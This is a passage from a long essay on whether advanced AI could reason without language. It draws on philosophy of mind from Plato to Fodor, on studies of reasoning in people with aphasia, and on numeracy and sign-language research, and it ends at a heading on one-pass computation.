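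Other researchers have kept the discrete symbols and dropped the words. *Token Assorted* replaces the first part of a written solution with codes from a fixed list that a network has learned. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) turns the vectors of latent reasoning into discrete codes, which a model can learn to predict as it predicts words, and claims this reduces the build-up of errors. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), the best results came from models that trained with continuous tokens but used ordinary discrete ones when answering.

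The forum post on error correction goes further and proposes cutting a model's vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to 1,000 or even 500, which would force the model to build its own compact language. A symbol from a list of 500 carries at most 9 bits, so this would narrow the channel further, while the bandwidth argument recommends widening it. Such a code could still round away errors and leave a record. But no textbooks are written in it, so the model would have to carry over what it had learned from ordinary text, and at first no person or other program could read it. People can already read Lean, and software can check it, but it can only help with ideas that someone has stated formally.

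## Whether intelligence without language is a coherent idea

Some philosophers conclude that wordless thought is impossible. If they are right, nobody can build a machine that thinks without language, however good its vectors become. The dispute draws on two old models of the mind. In one, thinking is a kind of talk. In the other, the highest minds see the truth directly, and only weaker minds have to reason.

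### Silent conversation and instant sight

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (Fowler's 1921 translation), Socrates describes thinking as "the talk which the soul has with itself". The soul asks itself questions and answers them, affirming and denying, until it reaches a decision, slowly or "with a sudden bound". That decision is its opinion. Socrates says he does not claim to know any of this.

The account has difficulty explaining mistakes. If having an opinion means telling oneself something, a person who takes an ox for a horse must tell himself that the ox is a horse, and Socrates doubts that anyone, sane or insane, has ever done so. He then tries a different model, a block of wax in the soul that keeps imprints of what a person has seen, heard or thought. In this model, someone who takes a distant stranger for Socrates has matched what he sees to the wrong imprint, which requires no silent speech.

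The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas describes a mind that does not reason in steps in *Whether an angel's knowledge is discursive*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He says people reach the truth by moving from one known thing to the next because of "the feebleness of their intellectual light". An angel that knows a principle sees at once everything that follows from it, as a person sees an object and its reflection together in a mirror. Aquinas considers the objection that a higher mind should be able to do whatever a lower one can, including building a syllogism (all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal). He replies that angels know syllogisms but do not need them to find anything out. His angels still understand how a conclusion follows from its premises, but they don't have to work from one to the other.

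Aquinas's angels are close to the popular picture of a superintelligence that "just knows". That kind of knowing is hard to transfer to a machine, because infinitely many theorems follow from the axioms of arithmetic. A finite machine can't store them all separately, so it has to work some out when it needs them. Aquinas sets no such limit on his angels, who have no bodies.

Kant gives a careful version of the idea in *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He calls human understanding "discursive" because it works through general concepts, which leave the details open. The concept of a tree fits both an oak and a pine, so we have to look to find out which is there. Kant contrasts this with an "intuitive" understanding, which would move from a whole to its parts. By intuition he means the direct presentation of a particular thing, not a hunch.

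Kant claims only that this idea contains no contradiction. He says he does not have to prove such an intellect possible, and he defines it negatively, as an understanding that is not discursive. He uses it as a contrast to argue that people explain living things by purposes because of the kind of mind they have, and that such explanations prove nothing about how living things came to exist. He adds that no finite reason of the same kind as ours, however much more powerful, could explain even a blade of grass by mechanical causes alone. On this view, making a human-like mind more powerful would not turn it into an intuitive one.

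According to Kant, an intuitive understanding would also be limited to actual objects, so it would have no idea that something might or might not exist. Nearly all the positions a chess engine evaluates never occur in the game. An intuitive understanding is therefore a poor model for any machine that has to choose between options.

### Davidson's argument from error

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known modern argument that thought needs language in *Thought and Talk* (1975), and set it out again in *Rational Animals* (1982). By "thought" he means states such as believing, wanting or intending that something is the case. His argument has three premises:

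1. A creature with any thoughts must have beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief must have a language.

An obvious objection is that people explain what animals do by crediting them with beliefs. They say, for example, that a dog barks up an oak because it believes the cat is there. Davidson agrees that such explanations work, but not that this shows animals have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's behavior equally well by saying that it wanted to destroy an airplane, and he would be wrong. Davidson concedes that animals are far more like people than missiles are, and that we often have no better way to explain what animals do.

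Davidson uses surprise to connect having beliefs with having the concept of belief. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, but empties the pocket and finds nothing. A loud noise could startle him without his having any beliefs about it, but to be surprised about the coin, he has to notice that what he believed was false, and that is a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that no creature could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind.

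The last premise depends on the idea of error. Having the concept of belief means understanding that beliefs can be false. Two people talking about the same object can disagree, so each has a use for the idea that one of them is wrong. Davidson uses the analogy of a person bolted to the ground, who can tell an object's direction but not its distance. A second viewpoint makes it possible to work out the distance, and he thinks language supplies the line between the two viewpoints. To complete the argument, he has to show that only communication could supply the idea of objective truth, but he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

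This is the weakest premise, and Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011) gives a simple case against it. Someone sees what looks like a man on a hillside, walks closer for two minutes and finds a small withered tree. Since men do not turn into trees, one of the two judgments must be wrong. The same observer at two different times provides both viewpoints, without any conversation. Ludwig adds that even if a second thinker were necessary, Davidson could not assume that creatures recognize each other as thinkers only through a shared language, because that is nearly what he set out to prove.

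Roskies, in *Davidson on believers*, attacks Davidson's argument with evidence from child psychology. In the section *Davidson's Master Argument*, she distinguishes several possible meanings of "the concept of belief". One is the understanding that another person can hold a false belief, which psychologists test for in children. Most findings put this at about age four, yet children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". They seem to have beliefs before they have the concept, which contradicts Davidson's premise that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Other experiments find the concept in children who can't yet talk. If those are right, his premise that the concept requires language is false.

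He probably meant something less demanding, a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies replies with an experiment on five-month-old infants. The experimenter placed a toy behind a screen, added a second one, and lowered the screen. The infants looked longer when only one toy was there. Roskies concludes that they had noticed a conflict between expectation and fact, and had given priority to what they saw.

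That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. A program trained to predict the next frame of a video also registers an error when a toy vanishes, then corrects itself to fit what the camera recorded, but few people would say that it has beliefs about its beliefs. Davidson could say that the infants were only startled. Ludwig's hillside example is harder for Davidson to answer, because he tried to prove that thought without language is impossible, and one possible case is enough to refute that.

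Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, defends a milder reading, on which Davidson shows only that nobody can ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. Suppose Fido wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, comes home. Fido may believe that his owner is home or that the President is home, and nothing he does will show which. A machine that reasoned only in vectors would raise the same difficulty, although engineers can also examine its hidden states and rerun it with small changes. According to Couto, Davidson thought that studying the brain was irrelevant to understanding the mind, and he would presumably have thought the same about studying a machine's hidden states.

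Even if Davidson's argument succeeded, it would do little to rule out latent reasoning. He held that a thinker must have a language, but he saw no reason to believe that "what we can't say we can't think", and he denied that thinking reduces to linguistic activity. A language model that talks with people but reasons in vectors could therefore meet his condition, if it really understands the people it talks to.

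### Giving and asking for reasons

A second argument starts from justification. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Sellars attacked the "entire framework of givenness", the idea that experience gives people knowledge before they have learned any concepts. He argued that calling a state "knowing" places it among reasons, where the person can be asked to justify what she says. He also held that all awareness of kinds and resemblances depends on language. Roughly, being aware of something as red means applying a concept, which means being able to recognize reasons for and against applying it, and people acquire that ability by learning a language.

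The weak point in Sellars's argument is the claim that applying a concept requires being able to justify applying it. A chess program that detects a check also rules out every move that leaves the king under attack. Detecting the check affects its next move in the right way, though the program has never justified a move. Sellars could reply that the program has no concept of check in his sense, but he would then need a further argument that a machine can't reason well without such concepts.

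Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars, argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that grasping concepts requires language. He starts from the premise that the content of a claim consists in its role in inferences. For example, "Ann is in Paris" implies that she is in France and rules out that she is in Rome. A parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red things doesn't know what being red implies or rules out, so it doesn't grasp the concept. His next premise is that inferences can be correct or incorrect, and that correctness isn't just a matter of what people regularly infer, since people regularly make mistakes. He then claims that only a social practice can create the difference between correct and incorrect inferences. In this practice, speakers keep track of what each of them has become committed to by making a claim, and whether each is entitled to it. Such a practice has to include assertions,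 and therefore language.

The most doubtful premise is that correctness must come from a social practice. Other philosophers, notably Ruth Millikan, derive standards from biological function. A heart that fails to pump is defective because natural selection favored hearts for pumping, whether or not anyone judges it defective. The program that checks proofs in Lean likewise separates valid steps from invalid ones without anyone judging them. Brandom could answer that people gave Lean's symbols their meaning and wrote its rules. That answer is less convincing for a machine that developed its own internal code by trial and error and fails at its task whenever the code misleads it.

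The philosopher Reza Negarestani applies this tradition to artificial general intelligence in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He imagines building a mind in stages, beginning with an automaton that can sense and respond, and argues that it would become a general intelligence only by joining a community of language users. He holds that general intelligence includes the ability to revise one's own concepts and aims in response to reasons. In his view, this requires rule-governed concepts, which exist only in a shared language.

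The weakest premise here is the opening definition. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a machine that designed medicines and ran factories would be highly intelligent even if it could not justify any of its aims. Negarestani could fairly say that the machine lacked something important, but that would be a disagreement about which abilities to call "intelligence" and would not limit what the machine could do.

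### Grammar without speech

Many philosophers accept that thought needs concepts but deny that it needs words. In *Thinking and Speaking*, McGinn argues that many animals and people think without uttering sentences inwardly. He adds that someone can utter a sentence inwardly without thinking what it means. Pompe-Alama, in a commentary on Roskies, suggests that philosophers overrate language because they are preoccupied with how their own thinking feels.

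Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) argues that minds think in an inner code that has a grammar but isn't spoken. Roskies uses this idea against Davidson in *Minor arguments*, an earlier section of her paper, arguing that even if thought had to be language-like, a creature could have Fodor's inner code without being able to speak or understand any public language.

Fodor's main argument is that children need an inner code before they can learn their first spoken language. He reasons that to learn what "dog" means, a child has to form and test a hypothesis, such as that the word applies to dogs, and must be able to represent that hypothesis before knowing the word. The weak premise is that learning always means forming and testing hypotheses. Training a language model adjusts its parameters slightly after each error, and this doesn't require representing a hypothesis about what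 "dog" means.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a different argument, aimed at the neural networks of the time, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. It is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, but hard to explain if each thought is a separate, unstructured state. Reusable parts also save storage. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, a mind can form 100 million thoughts of the type "John loves Mary" from only 1,100 parts. Joining any two of those thoughts with "because" gives 10^16 more.

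Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network cannot explain systematicity unless its representations are built from reusable parts, and that a network with such representations is only a new way to implement a classical symbol system.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that a vector can have structure without containing symbols side by side. In his method, the network multiplies a vector for each thing by a vector for its role and adds up the results. Suppose that John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (−0.8, 0.6). "John loves Mary" then becomes this grid of four numbers:

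| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1.8 | 2.6 |
| Row 2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Each of the four numbers depends on both John and Mary. To recover the lover, the network multiplies each row by the lover role. The first row gives −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is John's vector. Multiplying by the beloved role instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary's.

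Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that John's vector is not really present in the grid, since a calculation has to extract it, and that something absent cannot be a cause. In the same year, David Chalmers reported a network that turned active sentences into passive ones by working directly on their compressed vectors, without unpacking the words first. The structure of the sentences affected the result even though their separate parts never appeared. Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection, which has lasted better, is that a network can have vectors that combine systematically but nothing in its basic design forces it to, whereas people seem to be systematic without exception.

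The 1988 argument therefore gives good reason to expect reusable structure in any capable mind, but it does not show that this structure must resemble a sentence.

### Maps, and thoughts about thoughts

Elisabeth Camp's *Thinking with Maps* (2007) presents maps as a structured alternative to sentences. The parts of a map can be rearranged, so a mind that can map the mill north of the well can also map the well north of the mill. A mind that thought only in maps would therefore be systematic, even though its thoughts would have no subjects, verbs or grammar.

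For some purposes, maps are better than sentences. A thinker who stored the distances between ten landmarks as 45 sentences, one for each pair, would have to revise nine of them when one landmark moved, while someone with a map would move one mark. But an ordinary map has no good way to show that the well is either north of the mill or in the next valley, or that every village has a well that somebody dislikes. Mapmakers can add special marks for such things, but with enough of them the map begins to work like a language. A machine that thought only in maps could be very good at navigation but badly limited in law or mathematics.

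In *Thinking without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez argues that animals and infants have thoughts, because crediting them with beliefs and desires explains how they get what they want. But he denies that they can think about thoughts, for instance by asking whether a belief follows from the evidence. On his account, a thinker can examine a thought only by being conscious of it in a form that shows its logical structure. Maps and images do not show that structure. Fodor's inner code might have it, but people have no conscious access to such a code. Bermúdez concludes that thinking about thoughts requires sentences of a public language.

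The weakest premise is that only language could play this role. At the end of her argument in *Beyond interpretationism*, Roskies takes up Clark's suggestion that symbols let people treat their own thoughts as objects, and argues that the ability to use symbols might be enough for this, even without a full language. Bermúdez's argument also depends on people being unable to inspect their own neural code, a limit that machines may not share. A program can store its hidden states and pass them to another program as data. It is unclear whether the second program could judge those states as reasons or only detect patterns in them. If it could only detect patterns, a machine without language might reason well about the world but be poor at checking its own reasoning.

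### Whether neural networks have a language of thought

Recent philosophers have divided the question into smaller ones. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, list six marks of a language of thought:

- separate parts
- roles that stay the same whatever fills them
- predicates that apply to arguments
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
- usefulness in many kinds of inference
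- abstract content

They argue that these marks tend to occur together in human adults, and to some extent in infants and animals. But a system could have some and lack others, so researchers can look for each separately in a neural network.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023, *Nature*) trained a transformer on many small invented languages and then gave it new ones. After a few examples, it combined unfamiliar words about as well as people did. It still failed on kinds of sentence structure that its training had not covered, which is the sort of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted.

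Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They gave it patterns such as a word, a different word, then the first word again, and asked it to continue the pattern with new words. Early parts of the network converted the words into something like variables, middle parts worked out which variable came next, and later parts looked up the word that filled it. This resembles the separation of roles from fillers on the list, and it arose through training rather than design. But the task was very simple, and having variables for "same" and "different" falls far short of having "not", "or" and "every".

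Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether researchers could keep a log of what an AI system believes and wants over time. The log would list sentences such as "the user is in a hurry". The system wouldn't need to contain those sentences, any more than a room has to contain numerals for a thermometer to read 20 degrees. So even if a model's states translate well into sentences, that wouldn't prove it has a language of thought.

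### How much a mind could do without

The claim that advanced AI would think "without language" can mean three things, and they are not equally plausible. The most modest, intelligence without inner or outer speech, is coherent. Davidson's argument is the most direct one against it, but it depends on a premise he could not defend, and even he accepted that there could be particular thoughts nobody could put into words.

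The claim that intelligence could exist without any structured code is bolder. If "code" means something with a grammar, Camp's maps and Smolensky's vectors show how a mind could do without one, at least for some kinds of thought. If it means any reusable parts at all, the idea is still consistent, but no one could build such a machine. The philosopher Ned Block described one in 1981, a program that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. A table covering every sequence of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need 10^400 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

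The boldest claim is that a mind could be intelligent without thinking in steps, as Aquinas believed angels are. Kant defended a similar idea but showed only that it involves no contradiction, and both were describing minds very different from anything made of matter. Even one forward pass of a neural network is a series of steps, so the useful question for machines is how few steps a given problem allows, which computer scientists can partly answer with mathematics.

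## What people and animals can think without language

A stroke or infection in the left side of the brain can leave a person unable to follow or produce a simple sentence, a condition called aphasia. Researchers have closely tested a small number of people with severe aphasia, and some of them do sums and logic puzzles about as well as anyone else. If people think in words, these patients should struggle with both tasks.

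Brain scans of healthy people provide a separate test of whether thinking uses the brain's language areas. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, which increases where brain cells are working harder. Researchers first find each volunteer's language areas by comparing scans taken while the volunteer reads sentences with scans taken while they read lists of made-up words. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, describe these areas as a network in the left frontal and temporal lobes that responds to speech, writing and sign. The volunteer then does sums or puzzles in the scanner, and the researchers check whether the same areas respond.

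A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. A patient who reasons well after losing an area shows that reasoning is possible without it, although the brain may have had years to adapt. Patients who lose both language and reasoning are harder to interpret, because a stroke can destroy two neighboring systems at once. One clear case of intact reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than many cases of joint loss.

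### Arithmetic after the loss of grammar

*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) describes three men in their fifties with large injuries to the left hemisphere of the brain. One, S.O., had been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics. The men heard sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose which of two pictures matched. They scored 49, 32 and 38 out of 100. Guessing would give about 50, so they could not use grammar to tell who had done what to whom.

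Order matters just as much in subtraction, where 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers, yet the men got 40, 35 and 37 of 40 such problems right. They also coped with brackets, which put one expression inside another much as a sentence can contain a clause. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. The men got 45, 52 and 43 of 64 such problems right, and made the left-to-right mistake only four times, once and twice respectively. In another task, they had to keep writing larger numbers while staying below a limit. S.O. began with 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, and got to 2.99999.

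S.A., another of the three men, answered 36 problems from the 2, 5 and 10 times tables in 115 seconds, or about 3 seconds each. He took 508 seconds, or about 14 seconds each, to answer 36 problems from the 13, 15 and 18 times tables, which people don't usually learn by heart. He made no mistakes on either set. Given the difference in speed, he was probably recalling the familiar answers and calculating the others step by step, with almost no grammar to help him.

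*The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes an even clearer split in a patient with aphasia and a poor memory for words. This patient was very bad at recalling arithmetic facts but excellent at working them out from other facts, as someone might get 9 × 7 by subtracting 7 from 70. The popular picture of wordless thought would suggest the opposite, that quick answers would survive and stepwise methods would be lost.

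But the three men in the 2005 study still used symbols. They saw the problems in digits, which all three understood perfectly, and could write down intermediate results. So the study is good evidence that people can calculate without sentences. It also fits the experiments on small language models in which equations provided most of the benefit of written reasoning.

### Logic in two men with severe aphasia

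Logic is a harder test for wordless thought, because many philosophers have tied valid inference to the structure of sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues applied both methods to logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (2026), a study from Fedorenko's group at MIT with Varley as a co-author. Two men with severe aphasia took part: G.S., 50, and S.A., 78, who is apparently the S.A. of the 2005 study. Both scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had great difficulty working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

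In the first task, the men had to discover a hidden rule that turned one list of numbers into another. For example, 5, 7 might become 7, 5, 7. The rule could be to copy the last number to the front, or to mirror the list around its first number. The list 8, 6, 3 distinguishes these rules, because the first gives 3, 8, 6, 3 and the second gives 3, 6, 8, 6, 3. The men wrote down an answer, learned whether it was right, and went on to the next list. Testing on a rule stopped after four correct answers in a row.

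G.S. found 39 of 40 rules and S.A. found 19 of 25. Neither man differed significantly from a comparison group of 40 healthy people of similar age, who each tried 10 rules. This rules out the collapse in performance that one would expect if finding rules depended on grammar. But a test of one person against a group can miss a modest deficit, so S.A. may have been somewhat worse at finding rules than he was before his illness.

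The second task, from a standard intelligence test, showed an array of geometric patterns with one missing, and the men chose which of five pieces completed it. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26. These scores were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the published average for their ages, better than roughly 99 and 96 percent of people.

The team also scanned 29 healthy adults, though not all of them did every task. The table shows how much more the language areas responded during the harder version of each task, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal.

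| Task | Comparison | People | Extra response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sentences against made-up words | 29 | 1.55 |
| Number rules | Finding a rule against applying a known one | 17 | 0.26 |
| Logical arguments | Hard against easy | 23 | −0.04 |
| Shape patterns | Hard against easy | 17 | 0.15 |

Only reading and number rules produced responses reliably different from zero, and the response to finding a rule was about a sixth of the response to sentences. Finding rules and solving shape patterns strongly activated a different system, the "multiple demand" network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task. The logical arguments did not activate that network either, but activated other frontal and parietal areas. What people call reasoning therefore seems to involve several brain systems.

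The result for logical arguments is weaker than it looks because it comes from comparing hard arguments with easy ones. For example, volunteers read that a block can't be yellow if it is large. In the easy version, they then learned that the block was large and had to judge whether it followed that it wasn't yellow. In the hard version, they learned that it was yellow and had to judge whether it followed that it wasn't large. The language areas responded strongly to both versions, since people had to read them, and the extra difficulty made no difference to the response. If those areas contributed equally to easy and hard arguments, this comparison wouldn't show it.

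The patients could not fill that gap, because they could not read the arguments. The evidence that they can deduce comes from the shape patterns, which require both guessing rules and eliminating options. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two patients, that the field needs wordless tests of pure deduction, and that functional MRI may miss brief activity in the language areas. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (Coetzee and colleagues, 2023) used magnetic stimulation of the brain instead, and Kean's team regards the results as further evidence that logic and language are separate.

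### What the patients had kept

These patients had lost grammar but kept some words. In 2005, S.A. matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, think this remaining vocabulary is the crucial difference between patients who can reason and those who struggle to. Their own patients who had lost mainly grammar also reasoned fairly well, while those who reasoned badly could not produce meaningful language at all and failed at matching single words to pictures. They suspect that people who have lost only grammar can still talk to themselves in some form.

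Kean's team replies that larger injuries are also more likely to damage neighboring systems that do the reasoning. Some findings from slow brain diseases fit this explanation. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Macoir and colleagues compared 14 people with a progressive form of aphasia to 28 healthy people. The patients were worst at calculation, and their overall deficit with numbers remained after the researchers adjusted for each patient's language loss, so the disease was evidently harming more than language. Neither side has a decisive case, which would be a patient with no usable words who still did well on a wide range of hard problems. The evidence against grammar as the medium of reasoning is much stronger than the evidence against single words.

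Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is unlikely to be essential for any form of thought. They point to people with severe aphasia who can still plan, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. They also note that people with some genetic disorders have good language but limited reasoning, so language doesn't guarantee general intelligence.

They also argue that languages look as if communication had shaped them. Common words tend to be short, and words that belong together tend to stay close. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between linked words add up to 13. The total would be 22 if the verbs came after their objects while the prepositions stayed before their nouns, and few languages combine those two orders. Ambiguity also helps conversation, because speakers can reuse short words when context makes the meaning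 clear, but thoughts don't seem to be ambiguous.

This argument is less persuasive than the evidence from patients. Sentences that are easy for a listener to process may also be easy to use when talking to oneself, and a tool that developed for one purpose can serve another. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. But he argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory, and it is hard to see how his view would explain S.A.'s brackets.

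### Learning with language and thinking without it

The main limit of the aphasia studies is that the patients had used language for decades before they lost it, so they had learned what numbers, rules and reasons were while they could still talk. People may need words to acquire an idea even if they can later use it without them. To test this, researchers have studied people who never had the relevant words.

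The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In experiments by the psychologist Peter Gordon (2004), they often failed to match groups of more than two or three objects. Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) found that most Pirahã participants could match a row of spools with the same number of balloons while the row stayed in sight, apparently by pairing them up. When the experimenters hid the row, or dropped nuts one by one into a can, participants made more mistakes as the numbers grew. The researchers, two of whom later wrote the 2024 paper on communication, called number words a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of exact quantities. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) found mistakes even with the row in sight, in a village where nobody had taught number words.

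Pica and colleagues (2004) studied the Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, whose number words go up to about five. The Mundurukú could compare large groups of dots about as well as French adults, but did worse at exact subtraction once the numbers passed four or five. Mind Hacks' *Abstract structure need not be based on language* (2005) takes the dot result as evidence that number words are unimportant, but that task required only approximate judgments, which people can make without counting.

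These communities may have little use for exact numbers. Mind Hacks also describes a group in New Guinea who counted on a fixed series of body parts and quickly extended the system when money arrived. But needing exact numbers is not always enough to acquire them. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who used money and lived among people who count, but had never learned a conventional language. They didn't reliably match groups of more than three objects. Exact numbers above about three therefore seem to depend on learning a list of symbols, usually spoken words.

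The best-known evidence on understanding false beliefs also comes from Nicaragua. Nicaraguan Sign Language began among deaf children who first came together in schools in the late 1970s, and each new group of children made it richer. Pyers and Senghas (2009) compared adults who had learned the early version with younger people who had learned a later one. Participants completed picture stories in which a character was mistaken, for example about where an object was. The adults had few signs for thinking and knowing and mostly failed, despite having many more years of experience with people. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

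This is probably the strongest evidence that thinking about thoughts depends on language, a view that Davidson and Bermúdez hold in different forms. However, the sample was small, and people who picked up new signs were also having new conversations, so it is hard to separate the effect of the language from the effect of what they learned through it. Patients who lose grammar as adults can still pass tests of false belief. These findings suggest that language helps people acquire the idea of a false belief, but that they can then use it without sentences.

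According to Fedorenko and colleagues, deaf children who spend years with little or no language still learn to do mathematics, compare relations and follow chains of causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Complex thought therefore does not generally require language, even in childhood. Language matters more for some ideas than for others, and it matters a great deal for exact number.

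### The inner voice

Many people feel that they think in words because they hear an inner voice, but a fair number report having none. Fedorenko told Nautilus that inner speech therefore can't be critical for complex thought. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested people who report no inner voice and found that they were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed, but no worse at switching between tasks. Both conclusions depend on people's reports of their own minds, and someone who never notices an inner voice might still be using words.

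Other researchers block the inner voice by having volunteers repeat a word or syllable aloud while they work on something else. Performance often drops, which suggests the volunteers were relying on words. Kean and colleagues object that any second task takes effort, so the experiment needs an equally hard task without words for comparison, and many studies lack one. Repeating a syllable also mainly occupies the brain areas that control speech, not those that handle grammar and meaning. These objections are reasonable, but words may still play a modest role in thinking. A person who mutters "carry the two" is using a word to hold a result for a few seconds, much like writing down the digit.

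### Infants and crows

Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) tested for logical reasoning in infants of 12 and 19 months, the younger of whom could hardly speak. The infants watched an animation of two toys with similar tops. A screen hid both toys, then a cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. When the other toy came out from behind the screen, a viewer could work out by elimination which one was in the cup. The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to contain the wrong toy. Their pupils also widened when the inference became possible, which suggests mental effort before the cup's contents were shown.

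In Mody and Carey (2016), two-and-a-half-year-olds failed to use a similar "this or that" inference to find a hidden prize. They may have lacked the necessary words, or they may have had trouble keeping several hiding places in mind. The infants' success is also limited, since looking longer at a surprising picture requires much less than acting on a conclusion. For adults, at least, *Seeing inferences* finds that ruling out possibilities in wordless moving scenes activates a brain network much like the one for verbal reasoning. The paper attributes this similarity to both kinds of problem leading to the same logical form.

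Crows provide clearer evidence of thinking in steps. Gruber and colleagues (2019) gave captive New Caledonian crows a problem in several stages, each out of sight of the others. A crow had to use a stick to get a stone out of a tube, then use the stone to release a piece of meat, while ignoring a useless tool or apparatus. Several crows succeeded, so they must have kept track of objects they could not see and chosen one action for the sake of a later one. However, they had practiced each action separately beforehand, the plan was only about three actions long, and nobody has shown a crow doing anything like a proof.

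### What experts see at a glance

The classic evidence on intuition, in the sense of a judgment reached in one quick pass, comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. The master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, a good amateur about 8, and a beginner about 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master's advantage disappeared and all three placed only a few correctly. His advantage came from having learned, over years of play, to recognize familiar groups of pieces, not from a better memory in general. Recognizing these groups also gave him ideas about which moves to consider.

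The study had only three participants, and Gobet and Simon (1996) later found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, but the main result has held up well. It explains why a grandmaster can play a strong move in seconds and why the skill doesn't carry over to boards with unfamiliar patterns.

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. In a joint paper, they agreed that people should trust intuitive judgments only when the situation contains stable clues to what will happen and the person judging has had enough practice, with prompt feedback, to learn them (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). An experienced nurse may sense that a premature baby is getting an infection before the tests confirm it. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events don't have such clues,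 and their confidence doesn't show how accurate they are.

The fire commanders in Klein's studies had to decide quickly, and they usually recognized the type of fire and thought of one plan instead of comparing several. They then imagined carrying it out in a short sequence of steps to see whether it would fail. If it would, they changed it or tried another. Little of this thinking needed to be in words.

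Thinking without language can still take time and several steps, so evidence about wordless thought is not evidence about instant thought. S.A. took over four times as long on multiplication tables he had not learned by heart as on those he had. He and G.S. found rules by guessing, checking and guessing again, and the crows had to carry out steps in order. Some people reach good answers in one quick pass, but in familiar kinds of situations and usually after long practice.

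### How far this applies to machines

The human evidence disproves the claim that anything able to reason in steps must do so in natural language. If brains can work through brackets and number rules with their language areas damaged or quiet, nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing something similar in hidden states. This evidence does not show that present training methods would produce such a machine, or that it would reason better than one that writes out its reasoning.

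The brain research also doesn't support the claim that a system trained on text can only learn to talk. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) uses that research to separate a model's knowledge of the rules of language from its ability to use language for reasoning and other purposes. The distinction is useful for testing models, but it doesn't set a limit on them. Fedorenko told Scientific American that language models were "not so good at thinking", which she said fitted the separation in the brain. Later models are much better at mathematics, though they are still trained largely on text.

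A language model resembles the patients with aphasia more than an infant or a crow in that it acquires most of its concepts from language. The patients show that a mind can learn this way and later reason without sentences, so training on text doesn't necessarily make a model permanently dependent on words. But the patients had also spent decades seeing and handling things, and their brains had separate systems for reasoning that may have developed with little help from language. A text-trained model has no such experience, and brain scans can't show whether it has similar systems.

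People who lack number words give some reason for caution about dropping symbols altogether. Without such words, the Pirahã lost track of quantities once the objects were out of sight, while S.A. could still use written digits after he had lost his grammar. Kean and colleagues argue that natural language is too vague and ambiguous to be a good format for formal logic, and note that some AI systems do much better when they translate a problem into logical notation and pass it to a separate theorem-proving program. That is a reason to replace English with something more exact, which is different from replacing it with vectors.

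## Whether intuition can replace step-by-step reasoning

A machine that answered hard questions by intuition alone would have to compute each answer in one forward pass. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, have worked out fairly precisely what one pass can do. Their main results concern how many operations must happen in sequence, so they apply to reasoning in vectors as well as in words.

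### What fits in one pass

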